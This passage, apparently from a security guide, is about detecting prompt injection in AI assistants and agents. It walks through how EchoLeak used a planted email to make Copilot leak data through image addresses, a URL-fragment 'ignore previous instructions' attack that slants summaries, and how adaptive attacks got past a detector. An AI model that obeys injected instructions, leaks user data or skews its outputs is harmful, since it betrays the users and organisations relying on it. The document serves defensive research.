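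If Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak but doesn't block it, the operator's filter settings may have allowed it through, or the classifier may have had low confidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. In either case, the alert concerns only the prompt, so someone should read the reply and the tool calls to see whether the model complied. They should do this soon, because a successful jailbreak may already have led to an action. A single blocked prompt from a curious user rarely justifies this review.

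The operator should replace a leaked credential even if the user asked an innocent question, because whoever received it can use it. Other sensitive data is harder to judge, because a payroll assistant, for example, has to discuss salaries. Microsoft's 2024 list had a general alert for sensitive information in a reply. The newer list instead has a preview alert, also rated Medium, for kinds of sensitive data that the application's replies have not contained before. This alert does not run on new applications at first because it needs a history for comparison.

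### EchoLeak: a link that carries data out

A link can leak private data even if it doesn't lead to a phishing page. A web address can contain almost any text, and the server receives that text when a browser requests the address. If an attacker manipulates a model into writing private data into the address of a link, the data goes to the attacker's server when the user clicks. An image is more dangerous because many chat windows request it as soon as they display the reply, without the user clicking anything.

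EchoLeak was a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and write private data into an image address in its reply. The chat window then requested the image, which sent the data out. The employee saw what looked like a broken link or image.

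The researchers built a working demonstration of the full attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said it knew of no cases in which the flaw had been exploited against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both organizations classed the flaw as exploitable over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

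The lack of known exploitation is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims would have had little to notice. The attacker could write the email to instruct Copilot not to mention the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request carrying the data came from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have had no record of it.

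The evidence for EchoLeak comes from a research demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate what happened when they call it the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, that let a phishing email place inbox data in a clickable link. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* notes earlier flaws that leaked data automatically through images. Microsoft had fixed one in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed one in Claude, while OpenAI had at that time declined to fix one in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's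 *Aim Security details first known AI zero click exploit targeting Microsoft* (2025) makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first known AI vulnerability that let an attacker steal internal data without any user interaction.

A check against known phishing addresses would probably have missed EchoLeak, because an attacker can register a new domain for each theft that isn't on any list yet. In the version that required no click, the request also went through one of Microsoft's own services, whose address is unlikely to be on a threat list. The absence of phishing alerts is therefore weak evidence that no data has leaked through links.

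### Fixed rules for links and images

Because lists and classifiers miss some attacks, an application can instead apply a fixed rule when it displays a reply. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier that looks for injected instructions is probabilistic, whereas never loading images from external servers is deterministic because it prevents leaks through those images whatever the model writes. Microsoft took steps to block leaks through images after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and it also blocked certain untrusted links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon went further and fixed a similar leak in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by not rendering links at all.

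A fixed rule can have many more false positives than a classifier. Suppose an application produces a million replies, 3% of which contain a legitimate external image. Blocking all external images affects those 30,000 replies, while a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5% affects about 5,000. But the operator knows in advance which replies the rule will affect, and can warn users, host important images on the application's own server or show the address as plain text. The classifier's errors are harder to plan for because it may block one summary and allow another that differs by a few words, and a new version may make different errors.

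The total cost depends on how much users need the images. Suppose 100 of the million replies are attempts to leak data through an image, each leak costs 10,000, and the classifier stops 90 of them. The remaining leaks cost 100,000. If the classifier withholds a whole reply each time it raises an alarm, at a cost of 5 per honest reply, its false positives bring the total to 125,000. A rule that stops all 100 leaks costs 3,000 in total if each honest reply that loses an image costs 0.1. The rule becomes more expensive than the classifier if losing an image costs more than about 4.2 per honest reply, as it might in a shopping assistant whose users want to see the products.

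The rule blocks attacks well but is a poor way to detect them. In this example, the 100 attacks make up only about 0.3% of the replies from which the rule removes an image, so if every removal triggered an alert, an analyst would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. The application should remove the image and log the event. If the application normally has no reason to show external images, a single one is much stronger evidence of an attack and may deserve an alert.

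EchoLeak shows that the guarantee covers only what the rule blocks. Copilot already removed external links from replies, and the browser blocked images from sites not on an approved list. But the filter missed one way of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service could fetch outside addresses on request. Applying the rule after the chat window has interpreted the reply's formatting avoids the first problem, because the rule is then applied to the real address, however the model wrote the link. Avoiding the second means checking whether any approved site can pass requests on to others. Even careful designs can have gaps. Willison had been impressed by the protections against this kind of leak in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the tool.

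Each exception for a useful website restores some legitimate links but may also reopen a route for data to leave. Display rules also don't affect tool calls, so an assistant that can send email could still put the same data in a message. Microsoft sometimes relies on the user's consent for such actions. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

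## A reply differs from the usual ones: detection by statistical baseline

A baseline detector compares each reply with a collection of normal ones and flags any that differ too much, so it can react to an attack that nobody has seen before. Canary tokens and lists of phishing sites catch only what an operator knew to look for. However, most of the unusual replies a baseline detector could flag have nothing to do with an attacker.

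### How a baseline detector works

The simplest version has four steps:

1. The operator collects replies from a period when, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong.
2. A program turns each reply into features, which are numbers that describe it. Examples are its length, the number of links and the frequency of each short sequence of characters (a character n-gram). Another option is an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
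3. The program measures how far each new reply lies from the average normal reply.
4. It flags the reply if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A common way to measure the distance is to divide each feature's departure from its average by its standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the feature usually varies:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature *i* in the new reply, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation among the normal replies. If the builder's assistant writes summaries of 120 words on average, with a standard deviation of 30, a summary of 180 words is two standard deviations above the mean. If summaries contain one link on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a summary with three links is four standard deviations above the mean. A summary with both deviations has a distance of $\sqrt{2^2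 + 4^2}$, or about 4.5.

Operators can set the threshold without examples of attacks, for instance at the distance that only 1% of a collection of normal replies exceed. This fixes the false-positive rate in advance, but only for traffic that resembles the collection, and it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A small collection also makes the threshold imprecise, because only two of 200 normal replies lie beyond the 1% line.

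Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well the detector ranks items, so a detector with a high AUC can still flag most normal replies if its threshold is too low.

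### An AUC of 0.82 and a 92% false-positive rate

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a detector of this kind to monitor a model under prompt injection, and needed five rounds to reach a usable setting. An early version compared every reply with one overall baseline and reached an AUC of 0.82 on held-out replies. When the inputs became as varied as in realistic use, its false-positive rate rose to 92%, probably because an honest answer to an unfamiliar question can differ from the overall average as much as a manipulated answer does.

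Yin then compared each reply only with normal replies to the same test prompt. The false-positive rate fell to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack but fewer weak ones. Character n-grams caught more of the weak attacks but doubled the false-positive rate. Embeddings worked better, catching 75% of weak attacks with no increase in false positives.

No set of features reliably detected covert execution, in which the model carries out an injected instruction but leaves no trace of it in the reply. For example, an email assistant might forward a client's correspondence and then write an ordinary summary. The forwarding appears in the tool calls, so a detector that checks only replies misses it. Recall on covert execution stayed at 60%. If 30% of normal replies also trigger a flag, a flag is only twice as likely after covert execution as after normal behaviour.

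The paper does not state how many prompts, replies or attacks this experiment used, and all its case studies used one model family, deepseek-chat. The percentages may therefore differ a lot in other applications. The jump from a decent AUC to a 92% false-positive rate is still a useful warning to operators, who could make the same mistake by testing a detector on a narrow set of requests.

Replies are harder to compare in a deployed application because users rarely repeat a prompt word for word. An operator can group requests by type, with one baseline for email summaries and another for drafted replies. It can also send the application a fixed set of test prompts every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. That could reveal a lasting change, such as an intruder's edit to the system prompt, but not an injection in one customer's inbox. Datadog, a monitoring company, reports a similar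 limit for tool calls. In 656 agent runs, a baseline of clean runs worked on well-defined tasks and failed on vague ones.

Yin's final detector would also produce too many alarms for a person to review. If one reply in 10,000 is manipulated, a detector with 75% recall and a 30% false-positive rate flags 75 manipulated replies and about 300,000 normal ones in every million. About 0.025% of the flagged replies are manipulated.

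### A manipulated reply can look normal, and an honest one strange

In a scenario that Microsoft published in March 2026, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the address, after a # sign, for the model to ignore its previous instructions and summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers do not send this part of an address, the fragment, to the website, so the page looks normal and nothing odd would appear in the site's logs. But the analyst's summarising tool copies the whole address into the model's prompt, and the hidden text makes the summary more negative.

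The analyst receives a plausible summary with a slanted emphasis and may make a worse decision because of it. The tool sends no data to the attacker and takes no unauthorised action. A baseline detector would have little to find, because financial news is often bad and the tool normally produces some negative summaries. An investigator would do better to read the prompt, where the instruction is visible, or to compare the summary with the article.

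Microsoft recommends tools that remove hidden fragments from the input. This is a fixed rule, like a ban on external images, and it rarely makes a summary worse because few summaries depend on the fragment. An attacker who controls a page can still put the same instruction in its text. The scenario is based on a known technique, HashJack, but Microsoft does not present it as a real incident.

Harmless replies can also set off false alarms, especially after a model update. Suppose a detector flags summaries longer than 210 words, which is three standard deviations above the average of 120 that the builder measured. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, it flags about 0.13% of summaries. The vendor then releases a version that writes 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The detector now flags about 40% of summaries, although nobody has attacked the application.

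A new kind of request has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The first time the builder asks for a message in Polish, the message's character n-grams will be far from those of every English message in the baseline. The operator could exempt such requests from detection, but an attacker could then evade the detector by having the model write in Polish.

Before switching to a new model version, the operator can run a stored set of requests through it and build a new baseline from the replies. Someone should check a sample of the replies first, because an attacker may already have altered a document that the application reads. In that case, the new baseline may include manipulated replies, and the detector will treat similar ones as normal.

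### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

An operator who hosts the model can also examine its internal computations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B) that the next layer takes as input. An injected instruction might disturb these numbers even if the reply looks ordinary.

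*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a baseline built from the changes between layers. The method examines the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At each layer, it subtracts the hidden state before the layer from the one after it, and uses the distance formula above to measure how far the result lies from the average in a set of clean examples. It combines the distances from all layers into one score, allowing for layers that tend to vary together. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean examples exceed.

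The tests covered four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each with and without an injection. The detector caught every injection that explicitly ordered the model to do something else. In one email about a payment, an order to answer in cipher raised Llama-3's score from 3.5 to 19.0, well above the threshold of about 5.2. The false-positive rate was 13% to 19%, above the intended 10%.

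Malicious code was harder to detect when it appeared among other code. The detector caught all the code injections in emails, but for Llama-3 it caught only 43% of those in programming questions. In one missed case, the prompt with the malicious code scored lower than the clean version. A baseline of replies has the same weakness, because the method detects what is out of place, and code is expected in a programming question. The clean examples also have to come from the same kind of application, since a general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for emails or programming questions.

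The score is nearly useless for detecting ordinary factual errors. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58 in three models. This helps an operator who wants to detect attacks, because factual errors should not add many false alarms beyond those that normal requests already cause.

Min and colleagues propose withholding the reply whenever the score exceeds the threshold. With a false-positive rate of 15% and one attack in 10,000 requests, an application that did this would refuse about 1,500 honest requests for every attack it stopped.

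### Injection probes and their clean twins

A linear probe learns from examples of attacks as well as harmless cases. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has just read an injection. It adds little computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway. However, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the standard way of testing these probes makes them look much better than they are.

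They collected about 23,000 runs from each of six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the standard test, the attack examples are moments just after an agent has read an injection, and the harmless examples are other moments in the same runs. The two groups therefore differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, without the content or the model's hidden states, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

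To remove these clues, the researchers compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications it had seen in training, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins across the six models. It also flagged 98% of look-alikes, which are formatted like injections but contain a harmless notice, such as news that a meeting has moved.

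Kale and Vishwanath then trained a new probe, adding clean twins and look-alikes, which they call matched negatives, to its harmless examples. They also added attacks without special formatting to the attack examples. The new probe flagged 17% of clean twins and 11% of look-alikes. Part of the improvement came from using a different type of classifier, which flagged 59% of clean twins when trained on the old data, and the rest came from the new data.

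The cost was small in familiar applications but considerable in new ones. These are the medians at the default threshold, where a probe flags anything it rates as more likely than not to be an injection:

| Share flagged | Seen applications, standard probe | Seen applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
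| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks the agent fell for | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |

A stricter threshold changes the comparison. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of successful attacks there and the standard probe caught 79%. In new applications, the new probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When the researchers instead set the threshold using the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the new probe 74%. An operator should therefore test a probe on the application it will monitor, at the threshold it will use. Real attacks may also be harder to catch than AgentDojo's, which follow six templates and aren't designed to evade the probe.

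A correct flag from such a probe shows only that the agent has read an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested whether internal signals could also show that the model had obeyed one. It compared five signals on two models, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. The AUC for successful attacks ranged from 0.52 to 0.95.

On a Qwen model, PIShield, a probe that learns to recognise injections, had an AUC of 0.90 for attacks that the model ignored but only 0.64 for those that it followed. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, had an AUC of 0.69 for ignored attacks and 0.95 for followed ones. PIShield would be more useful for finding poisoned documents, and Attention Tracker for finding sessions that an attacker may have taken over. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security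 company Operant AI, adapted all five methods to their own test, so the results do not show which original method is best.

### When an unusual reply deserves more than a log entry

An unusual reply should normally go in the log, without an alert or a block. In the earlier cost example, where a compromise could cause a loss of 10,000, alerting became worthwhile at about a 0.3% probability of compromise and blocking at about 40%. If one reply in 10,000 is manipulated, a reply flagged by Yin's final detector has only a 0.025% chance of being manipulated.

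A good internal signal can justify a stronger response. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag implies about a 0.9% probability of an attack at the same base rate. That is enough for an alert under those costs, but an automatic second check by another model is cheaper and is the use Kale and Vishwanath intend. They assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which they say is close to the estimated rate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. At that rate, the same flag would imply a probability of about 49%, and a recruitment assistant might reasonably block on it alone.

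For Yin's detector to justify a block at the lower base rate, other evidence would have to multiply the odds of manipulation by about 2,700. That evidence could be an instruction in a tool output to produce exactly what is odd about the reply. An investigator can also remove the suspect text from the request and run both versions several times, with any tools that send or change data switched off. In Microsoft's scenario, if ten summaries with the fragment were harsh and ten without it were balanced, there would be little doubt that the fragment was the cause.

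Records of what the application retrieved can help find the suspect text. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing each document's identifier, source and age, its rank in the search results, and a hash of the excerpt that the model read. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so it can reveal that someone has altered a document since an earlier request. These records can also show whether many odd replies share a source. If a detector normally flags 30 replies in 100 but flags 60 of the 100 that used one document, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the document may cover an unusual subject, so the investigator should compare these replies with earlier ones that used the document before its last edit.

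A second statistical detector may add little if it reacts to the same oddity as the first. *DualSentinel* (2026) therefore combines two different kinds of test. The first looks for stretches of a reply in which the model is unusually certain of each next word. These can be a sign of a targeted attack, but they also occur in normal answers with only one obvious wording, so a separate check tries to tell the two apart. The developers report almost no false positives, though this is their own evaluation.

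If the investigator finds a matching instruction, the application should hold any pending action, alert someone and stop using the affected document. If flags instead rise for every user on the day of a model update, and the tool outputs contain nothing suspicious, the operator should rebuild the baseline.

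## Blocking what a detector flags: fifteen detectors inside an agent

Many agents include a small classifier that checks tool outputs, rather than the model's replies, for prompt injections. As with the injection probes, a flag is evidence about what the agent reads, not about what it does. But these detectors provide the clearest measurement of the downside of automatic blocking, because researchers can run them on tool outputs known to be harmless and count how many tasks they would interrupt.

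### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, along with two general-purpose language models acting as judges. The test inputs were tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task, and Liu ran these calls without a model to get the outputs a successful agent would have read. The data contained no planted injections, so all 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and all 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks were harmless.

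Liu then added injections to the data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching for the injected text, but this missed every copy of one common attack because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages. Detectors that caught those copies would have seemed to be raising false alarms. τ-bench has no built-in place for an injection, so Liu put them in product names, as a dishonest marketplace seller might.

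At the default settings, false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless outputs in either benchmark, while a 2023 detector called JasperLS flagged 78.5% in AgentDojo and 93.1% in τ-bench. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to change a password, and the password tool returns a record containing only the message "Password updated." PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave this record a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

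Blocking that message would not undo the password change, because the tool has already run. The agent would get no confirmation that the change had worked, so it might change the password again, or stop and leave the bill unpaid.

A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. Tools usually return structured records with field names and punctuation, and a detector may react to this format. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its recall barely changed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut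 its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can make changes like these without replacing the detector.

### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent usually reads several tool outputs during a task, and one false alarm can be enough to stop it. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, its errors are independent and the task involves *n* outputs, the probability that it stops the task is

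$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The AgentDojo tasks had 339/97, or about 3.5, outputs on average. With this value for *n*, the formula gives the predictions in the third column:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

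The predictions for ProtectAI v2 and Wolf Defender are close, but PIGuard stopped fewer tasks than expected because its false alarms were clustered. It flagged 100 outputs in 58 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 in 67. Once a false alarm has stopped a task, another in the same task does no further harm. Clustering is likely when a task calls the same tool repeatedly, because a detector that reacts to the format of one record will probably react to the next. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms were even more clustered, with 108 flagged outputs in 52 tasks.

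The formula also overestimates the total because tasks vary in length, and long tasks trigger several alarms while short ones trigger none. But the detectors ran on the same tasks, so this does not explain the gap between them. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since Liu's 95% intervals for the share of tasks stopped overlap, at 60% to 78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51% to 70% for PIGuard.

Longer tasks need a much lower false-positive rate. In *LivePI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents with access to email, private information and crypto wallets, an agent made 899 tool calls over 123 ordinary tasks, or about 7.3 per task. If each call returns one output, a 1% false-positive rate would stop about 7% of these tasks. To stop no more than 1%, the rate would have to be about 0.14%. If an agent reads 50 outputs per task, a 1% rate would stop about 39% of its tasks.

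In counting stopped tasks, Liu assumes that one flagged output always makes the task fail. An agent might instead recover, for example by finding the same information elsewhere. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that reads web pages. When the detector flagged a page, the application replaced it with a notice and let the agent continue. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and with no attacks present, the share of tasks completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. The agent therefore seldom recovered from a false alarm, although it has little chance to when a task depends on one page.

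### Recall at a false-positive rate of 1%

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but some detectors then miss nearly all injections. On AgentDojo, PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83, and at its default threshold it flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs and caught 73.1% of injections. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.82, and the share of injections it caught fell from 58.6% to 0.5%. Some harmless outputs score as high as the attacks, so a threshold that lets those outputs through also lets through most of the attacks.

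The next table gives recall at this stricter threshold. BIPIA is an older benchmark that places injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
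| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard scores highest on BIPIA but is among the worst detectors on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which probably explains the gap. The data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, and Liu found no copies of the benchmark attacks in its training sources.

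The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than their ranking by recall. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.67 for false positives at the default threshold and 0.28 for recall at 1%. An operator can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from results on someone else's agent, but much less about what share of attacks it will catch.

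The two judges were general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They received the user's request and classified whether each output was meant to make the agent do something else. They caught 54% to 78% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the best detectors. One judge's recall on AgentDojo was 55.3%, with a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. The interval was wide because a few harmless outputs with high scores determined the threshold.

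The false-alarm rate behind the AgentDojo recall figures may also be too low. The harmless outputs in that test, such as the password confirmation, come only from calls that no injection could reach. Liu's counts imply that PIGuard flagged 39 of these 195 outputs (20%), but flagged 61 of the 144 clean outputs (42%) where an injection could have been placed. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on confirmations may give more on emails and reviews, which an attacker can write.

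*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found similar problems with user prompts. Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2, on 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts worded like attacks. It caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.92 on the same prompts but caught only 23% of attacks at the 1% rate. On a larger benchmark without the deliberately confusing prompts, LLM Guard did better at the 1% rate than their own leading models.

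An operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to. Liu chose each threshold on the same outputs used to measure recall, which favours the detectors. Chen and colleagues set theirs on separate pages before running the test. For pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format, a stricter threshold lowered their detector's false-positive rate from 7.40% to 0.88%, but their published scores imply that recall also fell, from about 94% to 84%. The detector was trained on pages from the same collection, so an operator should expect worse results on unfamiliar sites.

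### Security writing and other text that resembles an attack

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 harmless documents that discuss or quote attacks, including white papers and accounts of hacking competitions. Corll's own classifier, which looks at short sequences of characters, flagged 51.9% of them, compared with 31 of 276 harmless texts (11%) in the main test. Raising the threshold reduced the rate on the documents about attacks to 12.3%, but Corll does not report how many attacks the classifier would then miss.

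The smaller Prompt Guard 2, which raised no false alarms on the tool outputs in Liu's study, flagged 21.3% of the security documents. A quoted attack contains the same words as a real one, so a classifier given only the text may be unable to distinguish an instruction from a description of one.

Suppose that 1% of the outputs an agent reads are security documents and that the detector never flags anything else. Its overall false-positive rate is then only about 0.2%, but a security analyst who asks the agent to compare five such documents has about a 70% chance of losing at least one to a false alarm, assuming independent errors. The people most likely to read about prompt injection would therefore often be unable to use the agent to do so.

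Other instruction-like text causes similar errors. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) tested a multi-layer defence on 500 harmless passages and measured a false-positive rate of 5.7%. Most of the errors involved text such as technical documentation that describes system commands. The study used models from around 2023, but much newer models also flag clean web pages. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of them when asked to look for injections, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%.

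If security documents were exempt from screening, attackers could disguise an injection as a security article. It is safer to tell the user which document was blocked, or to summarise it with a model that has no access to email or other tools. An injection might still distort the summary, but it could not make the model send anything.

### Models that follow injections they can detect

Chen and colleagues tested whether a separate detector is still needed when a capable model can recognise an injection. They used web pages from their BrowseSafe++ benchmark, which contains 38,675 pairs of pages that are the same except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

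In one test, each of fifteen models had to say whether a page contained an injection. In another, each model received the same page while carrying out a user's task, and a separate model judged whether it had followed the injection. The fifteen models followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the model that followed the injection had flagged the same page when asked to look for an attack.

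This does not mean that models follow 74% of the injections they can detect. The share of pages on which a model both flagged and followed the injection was 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra, 1.97% for GPT-5.5, 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19.74% for Claude Sonnet 5. Following an injection also does not always achieve the attacker's goal. In a stricter test that checked whether the goal had been met, the original injections succeeded in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model.

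The results suggest that an operator can gain protection by asking the same model to inspect a page before it starts the task, since asking seems to draw on an ability that the model does not reliably use while working. The check takes an extra model call for every page and produces the false alarms described above. The small detector that Chen and colleagues trained costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading commercial models, and flagged fewer clean HTML pages than any of those models.

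### The case for blocking

The best detectors have few false alarms and high recall. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those in τ-bench, where it would have stopped 1.6% of tasks. Wolf Defender would have stopped 3.1% of AgentDojo tasks and none in τ-bench. Both caught more than 70% of injections in each benchmark at a false-positive rate of 1%. Unlike an alert that arrives afterwards, blocking can remove an injection before the agent reads it.

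A defence that intervenes later can be similarly unobtrusive. The one in *LivePI* sent 8 of the 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Even if each review had occurred in a different task, at most 6.5% of tasks would have been affected. The defence also stopped every attack in the study's test suite, but the developers were evaluating their own system.

The test included only 339 harmless outputs, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.9%, which would stop about 6% of tasks with 7.3 outputs each. If only one output in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector with 82.2% recall and a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 120 harmless outputs for every injection it catches. Even if the agent would have obeyed every injection, blocking is worthwhile only if each wrongful block does less than about 1/120 of the harm of an attack. A wrongful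 block may do that little harm when the application skips one email and tells the user, but not when it abandons a long task halfway through.

The recall figures come from attackers who did not try to evade the detector, so Liu treats them as upper limits. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker. Even with these fixed attacks, no detector except PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA, caught more than 39% of the BIPIA injections that asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task.

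Chen and colleagues tested their detector against attacks that adapt. A program attacked an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rewriting the injection after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but after adaptation, attacks succeeded in 84.18% of tasks with the detector, compared with 93.55% without it. The detector made more difference early on, reducing success within eight attempts from 78.91% to 60.35%. It also reduced the success of attacks that aimed to change something, such as a file or a message, from 82.13% to 66.67%.

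Most of these successful attacks would not have looked odd to the user. In 182 of the 194 cases where an attack succeeded in changing something, the protected agent also completed the user's task.

On average, the detector increased the number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each failure as 64 attempts. The extra attempts help the operator only if the operator can see them. An attacker who has to practise on the operator's assistant may leave a series of blocked emails in its log, like the failed tool calls that David C recommends watching for. But an attacker who can use the same product from another account could practise there and send the operator only the version that works.

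An operator can test whether a detector is accurate enough by running it on the agent's tool outputs for a while without enforcing its decisions and counting the tasks it would have stopped. If the number is close to zero, the application can block flagged text, tell the user what it left out, and keep the text for an investigator.

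## Alerting an analyst to hijacked agent sessions

An injected instruction can send mail or move money only through the agent's tool calls, which the session trace records. A detector can therefore look for hijacked sessions by examining those calls, even if the injected text went undetected.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe the usual pattern in *DriftNet*. The agent begins with calls that serve the user, then reads a tool output containing the injection, and its later calls serve the attacker. In the builder's case, the agent would search the mailbox, read four emails and then send the correspondence to a stranger. Some hijacks are harder to spot because the agent returns to the user's task after one or two bad steps, or takes some harmless steps first. The text of a tool call may also look harmless. Forwarding a document is routine if the recipient is a colleague, so their detector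 checks whether the user knows the recipient.

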